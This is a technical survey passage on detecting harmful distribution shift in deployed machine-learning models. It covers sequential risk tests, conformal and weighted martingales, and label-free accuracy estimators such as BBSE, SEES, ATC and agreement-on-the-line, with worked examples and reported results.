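The gap between U and the average loss in the source sample depends on the method used to compute U as well as on the sample size. With 1,000 records and δ_S = 0.025, Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance of the losses, gives a gap of 0.043. Bounds that adapt to the variance are tighter, and in the simulation the gap was around 0.025 with the same number of records.

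The sequence of lower bounds L_t is a *confidence sequence*, which remains valid however often the operator looks at it. One way to construct it is to imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the risk is higher than some value m. Before each label arrives she chooses a stake λ, and the loss Z then multiplies her capital by

1 + λ(Z − m)

If the risk equals m, the game is fair, and by *Ville's inequality* the probability that her capital ever reaches 1/δ_T is at most δ_T. Capital that large is therefore strong evidence that the risk exceeds m. L_t is the lowest value of m that she has not yet ruled out in this way.

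The false alarm guarantee follows in one line. If the null hypothesis is true and both bounds hold, then

L_t ≤ R_target ≤ R_source + ε ≤ U + ε

so there is no alarm. A false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to fail, and the probability of that is at most δ_S + δ_T over the whole life of the monitor. The operator can also set a relative tolerance, such as a 10% increase in the risk, or a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%.

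### A worked alarm

Suppose a model errs on 10% of the source sample, the margin is 0.025 and the tolerance is 0.05. Then U is 0.125, and the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the target error rate passes 0.175. With δ_T = 0.025, this happens when the capital of a bettor against m = 0.175 reaches 40.

At a stake of 1, each error multiplies her capital by 1.825 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.825. If the target error rate is 0.175, the expected multiplier is 0.175 × 1.825 + 0.825 × 0.825 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. If the error rate is 0.30, the logarithm of her capital grows by about 0.046 per label on average. The logarithm has to reach log 40, or 3.69, which takes about 80 labels.

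Smaller rises take far longer to confirm. At a target error rate of 0.20, the bettor would need about 1,800 labels even with the best possible stake, which she would have to approximate from earlier losses. A rise to 0.16 is harmful if the true source risk is 0.10, but at that error rate the lower bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever passing 0.175. The margin creates a range of harmful shifts, here from 0.15 to 0.175, that the monitor will usually miss however many target labels it receives. Narrowing this range requires a larger source sample.

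### Repeated looks at the data

An ordinary test of the error rate limits the false alarm rate only for a single look at a sample of fixed size. Repeating the test every month raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. With fresh data each month and a 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 46% within a year.

When each test adds new records to the old ones, successive tests overlap, so false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary lower bound designed to fail at most 10% of the time. It stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it repeatedly as the sample grew to 1,000 records, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly exceeded 10%. The betting bound stayed within the limit in both cases.

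A correction for multiple testing restores the guarantee but reduces power. One option is to give the i-th look a false alarm rate proportional to 1/i², scaled so that the rates add up to 10%. By the 40th look, the rate is down to 0.004%. The correction treats the looks as if they were unrelated, although they share most of their data. In the simulation, the corrected bound was looser than the betting bound at every sample size.

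### Which labels the monitor needs

This method requires true labels from the target, because without them there are no losses to average. The labels can arrive late or cover only some cases. Amoukou and colleagues later extended the approach to streams without labels, but the extension requires further assumptions.

Labels for some cases are enough only if those cases represent the rest. A bank that investigates only suspicious transactions gets labels for an unusual group, whose error rate may differ greatly from the overall rate. Delay can cause a similar bias. A loan may default in its third month, but it counts as repaid only at the end of its term, so the earliest labels are nearly all defaults. The operator can avoid this bias and preserve the guarantee by waiting until every loan issued in a given month has a label, but this delays the alarm.

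### Gradual drift and the running risk

So far the target has had a single risk. If the target distribution keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the *running risk*, the average of the expected losses of all target records so far:

R^(t) = (1/t) Σ E[ℓ(f(X_i), Y_i)], for i = 1, …, t

The null hypothesis is then that the running risk never exceeds R_source + ε. The betting bound no longer applies because it requires every record to have the same expected loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence, which allows the expected loss to vary. They tested it on the two overlapping classes by raising the share of class 1 from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 percentage points, one step every 200 records. The monitor consistently detected the harmful increase in risk.

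However, an average over the whole history responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the model in the worked example has an error rate of 10% for its first 10,000 labelled cases and 30% from then on. The running risk passes 0.175 only after another 6,000 cases, whereas a test that began at the change would need about 80.

One remedy is to start a new test at every record and raise an alarm when any test rejects its null hypothesis. This guarantees an average of at least 1/δ records before the first false alarm, whereas a single test limits the probability of ever raising one to δ. With δ = 0.01 the guarantee is only 100 records, so δ has to be much smaller than for a single test.

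### Results for the risk test

In the label-shift simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas drew up to 2,000 target records for each of 20 class mixes, with class 1 making up between 10% and 90% of records. More harmful shifts triggered alarms more often and after fewer records. The source error rate of 12.7%, the margin and the tolerance put the alarm threshold at about 20%. The shift becomes harmful when class 1 makes up 44% of records, but the model's error rate doesn't reach the threshold until class 1 makes up about 53%. Even with 1,000 source records, the monitor will therefore usually miss a fairly wide range of harmful shifts.

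The experiments on images show that how severe a corruption looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in its error rate on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted versions of the same digits. Of the corruptions they tried, which included motion blur and zigzag lines, only translation, which moves the digit within the image, was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest to a person. Five separately trained networks gave the same result.

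A second experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs, and a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each image. The risk was the probability that this set omits the true label, not the error rate of a single best guess. The model was designed to keep this risk to 10%, and the tolerance was 5 percentage points. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest was consistently harmful. The label sets also grew larger on foggy images, so they became less informative even where the monitor correctly reported no harm.

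### Conformal martingale tests

An older sequential method tests for a change in the data. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide when a model needs retraining. The null hypothesis is that the records are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent records from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable.

The method gives each new record a score, such as the true label minus the prediction. The record's *conformal p-value* is the share of records so far with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If the records are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor can bet against that even spread. A bet on small p-values multiplies her capital by 1.5 − p, and a bet on large ones multiplies it by 0.5 + p. As long as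 the records are exchangeable, her capital is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If she starts with a capital of 1 and an alarm is raised when it reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red wines, on which the models did much worse. The table gives the median number of red wines before an alarm at a threshold of 100.

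| Score | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Signed error of a neural network | 55 |
| Absolute error of the same network | 88 |
| Absolute error of a support vector model | 720 |
| Distance from the inputs to the nearest training record | 29 |

The fastest score uses no labels or predictions. An alarm was appropriate here because the models had become less accurate, but this score would also respond to new inputs that a model handles well. Vovk and colleagues note that scores based on errors are less prone to this. If a moderate covariate shift hardly changes a model's errors, the test raises no alarm, which is correct when there is no need to retrain.

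Podkopaev and Ramdas reply that even a score based on errors does not separate harmful from benign shifts. In their two-class simulation, they let the share of class 1 drift from 10% to 45%, which is essentially benign, and from 50% to 85%, which is harmful throughout. The martingales behaved much the same in both cases, because each p-value compares a record with earlier records in the stream and not with a fixed source risk. If a harmful shift is present from the first record, all the records are exchangeable and the null hypothesis is true. The capital can also stop growing, or even shrink, some time after a shift, as new records are increasingly compared with others from the new distribution.

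Starting the stream with source records helps, but when Podkopaev and Ramdas included 100 of them in one simulation, most runs still missed a shift that raised the error rate by more than 10 points. Vovk and colleagues started with 1,000 white wines and used a different betting strategy, so the small number of source records may explain much of the poor detection.

### Weighted martingales

Exchangeability is too strict a null hypothesis for an operator who expects the inputs to change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the weaker hypothesis that P(Y|X) is the same in source and target and that an estimated importance weight w(x) is correct. The method counts each earlier record in proportion to its weight when calculating the p-value, so that the comparison reflects the target mix of inputs. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever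 reaches c times its initial value is again at most 1/c.

WATCH runs two martingales. The first scores only the inputs, without labels. When its capital passes a threshold, WATCH starts using a classifier to estimate weights that correct for covariate shift. The main martingale uses these weights and scores each prediction against its true label, so WATCH still needs labels. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the diagnosis is concept shift. If both do, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. This rule will give the wrong diagnosis when a concept shift coincides with a mild covariate shift, because both martingales then raise an alarm.

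The weights prevented unnecessary alarms. On medical-expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues created a covariate shift under which the model's prediction intervals contained the true value at least as often as before. On average, the unweighted martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. On photographs, the weighted martingale stayed below its threshold for mild and moderate changes in brightness and exceeded it for the most severe.

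Prinster and colleagues compared their method's delays in detecting concept shifts with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test. They applied the risk test to the rate at which intervals miss the true value, with a tolerance of zero. The first two columns of delays are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for versions that in effect restart at every record and average at least 20,000 records before a false alarm.

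| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Risk test | Weighted martingale, restarting | Risk test, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted martingale was more than three times as fast in the first comparison. Most of that advantage disappeared in the second, and the restarting versions were practically equal on the bike-sharing data. But restarting the risk test takes much more computation, because the work grows with the square of the number of records.

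Besides the difference in speed, WATCH still doesn't test the risk. In the earlier example with two groups, a move from equal shares to 20% A and 80% B raises the error rate from 12.5% to 17%. WATCH should not raise an alarm, because P(Y|X) stays the same and a classifier could easily estimate the weights, so its null hypothesis is true. Its weighted prediction sets would adapt to keep their coverage, but an operator who uses the model's single best guess would get more errors and no warning. A concept shift that makes the model more accurate does violate the null hypothesis, so WATCH would be correct to raise an alarm even though the error rate fell.

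The guarantee also depends on exact weights, but WATCH estimates them as it runs. Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work.

### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

When true labels are scarce, the risk test is slow because its estimate of the target risk is noisy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the noise with *synthetic labels*, which a second model assigns to unlabelled cases. In its simplest form, the estimate is

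average synthetic loss on unlabelled cases + average (true loss − synthetic loss) on labelled cases

Suppose the deployed model has an error rate of 12% on a large unlabelled sample, judged by the synthetic labels. On 100 labelled cases, its error rate is 14% by the synthetic labels and 20% by the true ones. The synthetic labels understate the error by 6 points on these cases, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 12% + 6% = 18%.

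The correction makes the estimate unbiased however poor the synthetic labels are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step come from the same distribution. The monitor applies the same alarm rule to the running risk, and its probability of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ_S + δ_T. Unlike a label-free monitor, this monitor needs no assumption about the quality of the second model.

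The quality of the synthetic labels does affect the delay. Suppose the error rate is 50% whether it is measured with true or synthetic labels, and each step brings one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. With true labels alone, the variance of the estimate at each step is 0.25. Perfect synthetic labels would reduce it to about 0.017, but synthetic losses unrelated to the true ones would raise it to about 0.52. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore multiply both synthetic terms by a factor η, chosen from earlier data to minimise the variance. If the synthetic labels are useless, η should be close to zero, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on the true labels.

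They tested the monitor with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In one experiment, the deployed model classified images that gradually became noisier. In another, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200.

| Experiment | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
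| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A label-free monitor raised no alarm on the noisy images during the experiment. Compared with using true labels alone, adding a labelling model gives a modest gain, with alarms 30 to 40 steps earlier out of delays of 200 or more. The gain depends on which labelling model is used. With η fixed at 1, the alarm for the harder questions came at step 528 on average with the weakest model, hardly earlier than with true labels alone, and at step 461 with the strongest. Choosing η from the data brought these forward to steps 509 and 450.

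The deployed model can also supply the synthetic labels. This would be useless with the 0/1 loss, because the model's prediction would always match its own label and the loss would always be zero, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues used a squared loss on its predicted probabilities. On the noisy images, this monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 790 for a monitor using only true labels.

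Unless otherwise stated, these experiments allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is far more than many operators would accept. A stricter limit would lengthen both monitors' delays. In simulated runs of the question-answering task without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

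## What unlabelled data can and cannot say about performance

Without true labels, an operator has to estimate the risk from the target inputs and the model's outputs. These do not always determine the risk, as the earlier case in which every label flips shows. If a yes-or-no model is right for 90% of the records in one target population, it is right for only 10% in a population with the same inputs and the opposite labels. The unlabelled data are identical, so an estimate that is correct for one population is off by 80 percentage points for the other.

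*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even if a method has the full labelled source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs, it can determine the target accuracy of every classifier only if this information and its assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the target.

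When there are two classes and the unlabelled data fit two different versions of P(Y|X), the data can't determine the accuracy of every classifier. A classifier that predicts class 1 wherever the first version makes class 1 more probable than the second does, and class 0 everywhere else, is more accurate under the first version. Knowing P(Y|X) would also be enough to work out the best possible classifier for the target, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

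Estimating a particular model's error rate from unlabelled data always requires some assumption, but it may be a weaker one than estimating P(Y|X) requires, because the error rate is a single number and mistakes about P(Y|X) can cancel out.

### One set of inputs, two error rates

Two reasonable assumptions can give quite different answers. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two normal distributions, the same form as the two overlapping classes in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation. In that simulation, 25% of source records belong to class 1 and the model's error rate is 12.7%. Suppose the target inputs are distributed as if 75% of them came from the class 1 distribution.

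If this is a label shift, 75% of the target records belong to class 1, and the error rate is 26%. If it is a covariate shift, a record at any given point is as likely to belong to class 1 as in the source, and the error rate is about 18%. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier in this setting, so no method can be right in both cases.

Importance weighting gives an estimate of 18%. The method is exact for a covariate shift when the supports overlap and the weights are correct, but if the shift is in the labels, the estimate here is 8 points too low.

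Leest and colleagues note that weights over many features are hard to estimate, so some methods weight only by groups of records that are relevant to the model's loss. Garg and colleagues tested a version that groups records by the model's confidence. This version assumes that the error rate at each confidence level is the same in source and target, which is different from assuming that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

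### Label shift and the confusion matrix

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the model suddenly predicts it for 5% of patients. The true rate could be higher or lower than 5%, because the model misses some cases and flags some patients who don't have pneumonia.

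Their method, *black-box shift estimation* (BBSE), assumes label shift. If ill patients produce the same kinds of X-ray as before, the model detects the same share of them as before, and the same applies to its false positives. With p for the source, q for the target and ŷ for the prediction, this gives

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

and the sum runs over the classes y. The left-hand side is the share of each prediction in the target, which requires no labels. The terms p(ŷ, y) form the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each prediction occurs with each true class, and come from labelled source data. Solving the equations gives a weight for each class, and the average source loss with these weights is the estimated target risk.

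Take the earlier diagnostic model, which detects 80% of ill patients and gives a false positive for 5% of the others. With a prevalence of 10%, it reports the disease in 12.5% of patients. Suppose that share rises to 27.5%. The estimated prevalence is then

(27.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 30%

The model misses a fifth of the 30% who are ill and wrongly flags a twentieth of the 70% who are not, so its estimated error rate is 6% + 3.5% = 9.5%, up from 6.5%.

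Apart from sampling error, the estimate is exact if P(X|Y) is unchanged, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible. This holds even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, because the matrix already accounts for its mistakes. Epidemiologists used a form of this estimator in the 1960s to correct the results of screening tests.

The method fails if something other than a change in prevalence produced the extra positives. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a new X-ray machine creates artefacts that the model mistakes for disease. The false positive rate must have risen to about 21.7% to produce 27.5% positives. The true error rate is then 21.5%, but BBSE still estimates 9.5%.

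A weak model also makes the prevalence estimate imprecise, even under a pure label shift. If a model predicts the disease in 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the method divides by the difference between these rates, which is only 0.10. A sampling error of 1 percentage point in the share of positive predictions then becomes an error of 10 points in the estimated prevalence. If the two rates are equal, the confusion matrix is not invertible and the method cannot be used.

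### Labels and a few features

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow labels and features to shift together, under an assumption called *sparse joint shift*. The label and a small set of features I can change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and I must stay the same:

q(x_rest | x_I, y) = p(x_rest | x_I, y)

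Label shift is the special case where I is empty. If I contains only age, the assumption means that each age group has its own label shift. An operator who knew that age was the shifted feature could apply the confusion-matrix method to each age group separately. SEES, the method of Chen and colleagues, also has to find I.

For categorical data, SEES tries every set of features of a given size. For each set I, it looks for the weights w(x_I, y) that make the source data best match the target, comparing the joint distributions of small groups of features and the model's predictions. It keeps the set with the best match and uses its weights to estimate the risk. A second version, for continuous data, fits weights using all features at once, with a penalty that excludes most of them.

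Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts the results of COVID-19 tests. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people test positive. In the simulated target data, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people do, as if a new variant mainly affected older people. The correct weight is therefore 80/40 = 2 for older people who test positive and 20/60 ≈ 0.33 for older people who test negative.

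| Method | Assumption | Estimated fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SEES | Labels and a few features shift | 16.7 points |
| BBSE | Label shift | 26.3 points |
| KLIEP, an importance-weighting method | Covariate shift | 1.6 points |
| True value | | 15.5 points |

SEES also correctly identified age as the shifted feature. This was not obvious from the marginal distributions, because the share of each age group had stayed the same while most other features had changed.

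With unlimited data, SEES is exact if the assumption holds and the remaining features differ enough between the classes. If symptoms were equally common among older people with and without the virus, the unlabelled data would contain no information about the share of positives in that group. The set of shifted features also has to be small. Chen and colleagues show that the target may not be identifiable if more than half of the features can shift. A more common problem would be a variant of the virus that changes the symptoms, because the assumption requires the distribution of the remaining features given age and infection to stay the same.

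The simulated shift was designed to satisfy the assumption, so natural shifts are a better test. Chen and colleagues trained models on census data from one US state and estimated their accuracy in other states. They did the same with insurance data from one year and estimated accuracy in other years. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

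| Task | SEES, continuous | SEES, categorical | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version of SEES was the most accurate throughout, but the categorical version was slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data. Under a pure label shift, both versions did slightly worse than BBSE, presumably because they have more weights to estimate. Their errors also tended to grow as more features shifted along with the label.

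### Data faults that leave the labels unchanged

Estimating performance after a data fault requires yet another assumption. Clalit's new testing kit changed the recorded LDH values but not the patients' health, so P(Y|X) changed and covariate shift does not hold. If each target record is a source record with altered features and the same label, one can try to match target records to source records, copy the labels across and score the model's predictions on the altered features against them.

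*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) estimates labels in this way with *optimal transport*, which matches two samples by moving the points as little as possible overall. It then uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in performance among the features. The estimate is exact if the matching finds the right labels, but it fails if the population has really changed. If LDH values had risen because more patients had tissue damage, copying the old labels would hide the increase in hospitalisations. The unlabelled LDH values could look the same in both cases, so the operator needs outside information, such as the laboratory's purchase records. Leest and colleagues observe that most research on label-free estimation relies on strong assumptions about where a change comes from, whereas population changes and data faults can occur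 together.

### Calibrated confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and their *confidence* is the highest of these probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if its predictions at each level of confidence are correct that often, for example 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.8. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence:

estimated accuracy = E_target[confidence]

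This is exact if the model is calibrated on the target. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers usually correct the confidence first. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T, fitted to the labelled source data, before converting them to probabilities. A second correction, *difference of confidences*, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. It is exact if the model is overconfident by the same amount in both distributions.

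Good calibration on the source doesn't guarantee good calibration on the target, even under a pure covariate shift. For example, the model that errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B could assign 87.5% confidence to every prediction. With equal groups, its accuracy is also 87.5%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the mix moves to 20% A and 80% B, accuracy falls to 83% but average confidence stays at 87.5%.

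*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces an estimator designed for this problem, *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation* (PAPE), for binary classifiers on tabular data. NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software, has adopted it. PAPE adapts the calibration to the target distribution. In the example with two groups, recalibrating on source records weighted to the target mix would lower the confidence to the correct 83%.

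PAPE builds on an earlier method, *confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE), which can estimate accuracy and other metrics. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) explains that calibrated scores give a probability distribution for each cell of the confusion matrix. Suppose a model gives three patients disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and reports the disease when the probability is above 0.5. The expected number of true positives is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, and the expected number of false negatives is 0.2. The expected numbers of false positives and true negatives are 0.4 and 0.8, so the expected accuracy is 2.4/3, or 80%. Estimating metrics such as recall requires the full distributions, because the denominator, the number of ill patients, is unknown.

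None of these corrections protects against a change in P(Y|X). As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns, a model can remain confident in predictions that have become wrong. In the example of the two overlapping classes, a model whose probabilities exactly match the source P(Y|X) would give an estimated target error rate of 18%, the same as importance weighting, but the true rate is 26% if the shift was in the labels.

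### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which doesn't treat confidence as a probability. It has two steps:

1. On labelled source data, find the threshold t at which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On unlabelled target data, take the share of cases with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

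If the source error rate is 10%, the threshold is the confidence level that 10% of source cases fall below. If 18% of target cases fall below it, the predicted error rate is 18%. Confidence can be measured as the highest class probability or as the *negative entropy*, which also depends on the other probabilities.

The cases below the threshold don't all have to be errors. Among 1,000 source cases, the 100 below it might include 55 wrong predictions and 45 correct ones, while another 45 wrong predictions lie above it. The estimate is correct because these two groups of 45 balance. In general, ATC is exact if

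P(correct and below t) = P(wrong and above t)

in the target. Suppose 180 of 1,000 target cases are below the threshold, of which 110 are wrong and 70 are correct. If 70 cases above the threshold are wrong too, the true error rate is 18%, as predicted. If the shift has produced more confident mistakes and 160 cases above the threshold are wrong, the true error rate is 27%.

Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds for a simple type of shift. Each record has a reliable feature, which always indicates the right class, though with varying strength, and a *spurious* feature, which usually agrees with the class but has no fixed relation to it. Suppose the strength is spread evenly between 0.5 and 10.5, and the classifier adds 2.5 to it when the spurious feature agrees with the class and subtracts 2.5 when it disagrees. The prediction is wrong if the total is negative, and the confidence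 depends on its distance from zero.

The classifier therefore errs only when the spurious feature disagrees and the strength is below 2.5, which happens in 20% of the disagreeing records. A threshold at a distance of 1 from zero also selects 20% of the disagreeing records, those with strengths from 1.5 to 3.5, and no other records. If the share of disagreeing records rises from 10% to 60%, the true error rate and the ATC estimate both rise from 2% to 12%.

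But if the reliable feature also becomes weaker, the estimated error rate is too low. Suppose the target strengths run only from 0.5 to 3. The classifier is then wrong on 80% of disagreeing records, but only 60% of those records fall below the threshold. With 60% of all records disagreeing, the true error rate is 48% and the estimate is 36%. Garg and colleagues also find that narrowing the range of the reliable feature makes ATC overestimate performance.

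For the two overlapping classes, ATC estimates an error rate of about 21%. The true rate is 18% if the shift is in the inputs and 26% if it is in the labels, so using ATC is not equivalent to assuming either kind of shift. ATC relies on an assumption about how a model's confidence relates to its mistakes, which is difficult to translate into facts about the world that an operator could check.

### Agreement between models

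Another group of methods compares the predictions of several models. The simplest trains two networks on the same data with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which they disagree. This works if a collection of such networks, voting together, is calibrated on the target. If the networks make the same mistakes, such as misclassifying foggy images in the same way, they agree and the estimate is too low.

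Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement less directly. For many shifts, a graph of target accuracy against source accuracy for a large set of networks is nearly a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that, when this is so, the agreement between pairs of networks also falls on a straight line, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

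Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (97.5% becomes 1.96, for example), which makes the lines straighter. The second equation requires no labels, so an operator can estimate a and b from it and use them in the first equation.

For photographs with simulated fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has a position of 1.645, so its predicted target position is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.3%. The true accuracy line for these photographs had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, which gives 87.4%. Using the agreement line instead of the accuracy line therefore causes an error of about 1 percentage point. Baek and colleagues' more accurate version also uses how often the model of interest agrees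 with each of the others.

The method is exact if both lines are straight and identical. It needs at least three models, which can be versions of one network saved at different stages of training. With such versions, the average error was 2.2 points on a new collection of small photographs and 3.6 points on a new version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For methods other than neural networks, such as random forests and linear models, the two lines had different slopes, so the estimates would be biased.

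It also fails on some natural shifts. For tumour images from different hospitals, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in target accuracy between networks and 23% of the variation in agreement. Baek and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an operator who sees a poor fit for agreement knows not to trust the estimate. This check is useful, but a good fit does not prove that the estimate is correct. Reversing every target label in a two-class problem would leave all the agreements unchanged and make the accuracy estimates completely wrong. The check relies on the observation that when agreement follows a straight line, accuracy usually does too.

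### Comparisons of accuracy estimates

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods on images and text. The next table shows some of their results as the average absolute error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. All methods used temperature scaling, and ATC used negative entropy.

| Shift | Average confidence | Weights on confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
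|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| New subtypes of living things | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was off by more than 11 points when the target contained subtypes the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar kinds within a familiar class of animals. An operator would particularly want a warning in this case, because the source data provide little evidence of how the model handles the new subtypes.

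Later in 2022, Baek and colleagues compared their agreement method with ATC on a different set of networks. None of the methods they tested was accurate on every shift. Where the agreement line fitted well, the agreement method and ATC were similar. On satellite images, for example, their average errors were 1.3 and 1.5 points. On the new version of ImageNet, ATC was better, at 1.1 points against 2.1. On the tumour images, where the line fitted badly, the agreement method was off by 5.5 points and ATC by 11.9. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the agreement method was off by 5.0 points and ATC by 12.1, but average confidence did better than either, at 4.5.

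The newest comparison covers *class imbalance*, where some classes are much rarer than others. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that a single correction for all classes can make the overall accuracy estimate right while leaving the model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, instead fits a separate temperature or threshold for each predicted class.

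Li and colleagues tested the method on three image-classification tasks: two sets of everyday photographs with simulated corruptions, and skin lesions from seven collections that the model had not seen. Separate thresholds reduced the average error of ATC from 4.4 to 3.5 points, or from 4.5 to 2.9 when temperature scaling was applied first. The error of average confidence fell only from 7.3 to 7.1.

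They also combined several estimators into an ensemble and compared it with the best earlier method for each metric. The errors are again in percentage points.

| Metric | Best earlier method | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Area under the ROC curve (how well the scores rank cases) | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

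The ensemble was better throughout, but its precision estimates were off by an average of 24 points, which makes them nearly useless for these tasks. Accuracy is easier to estimate because it pools all the cases, whereas the other metrics here are averages over classes, some with very few examples. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of estimators for each task and metric, so the figures may be somewhat better than an operator could expect on a new task. They left agreement-on-the-line for future work, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two approaches is now more accurate.

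The results also depend on the type of shift. Simulated corruptions made up 190 of the 197 test conditions for classification, although the skin lesions counted for a third of the average. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. They advise users to check that the labelling rules and the population have not changed, and to test a small labelled sample if the shift is severe.

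Separate thresholds help with label shift but don't remove the problem. When the target contained only the two rarest classes of everyday photographs, separate thresholds reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large. Using a threshold for each predicted class assumes that a positive result at a given confidence is about as likely to be correct as before. But when the prevalence halved in the earlier diagnostic example, the share of positive results that were correct fell from 64% to 46%, even though the model's error rates among ill and healthy patients hadn't changed.

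### Label-free estimates for language models

*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a language model's accuracy from how consistently it answers questions that require several steps of reasoning. Across twelve models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. For each dataset, a straight line fitted to the accuracy and consistency of eleven models predicted the accuracy of the twelfth from its consistency alone, with an average error of about 3.0 points.

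The line gives an estimate of the twelfth model's accuracy without labels, but fitting it requires the true accuracy of the other eleven models on the same dataset. An operator who has the labels for that dataset could use them to score the twelfth model directly. The method may save work when the other models' accuracies are public but the labels are not. It does not yet solve the problem of estimating a deployed model's accuracy on new questions, because the line fitted to the old questions may not apply to them.

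*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) deals with new datasets more directly. A second model predicts, for each input, whether the first will make an error, and the estimated accuracy is 1 minus the share of inputs on which it predicts one. The estimate is exact if false predictions of error are as common as missed errors, the same kind of balance that ATC requires. It fails if new kinds of question cause errors that the second model doesn't predict.

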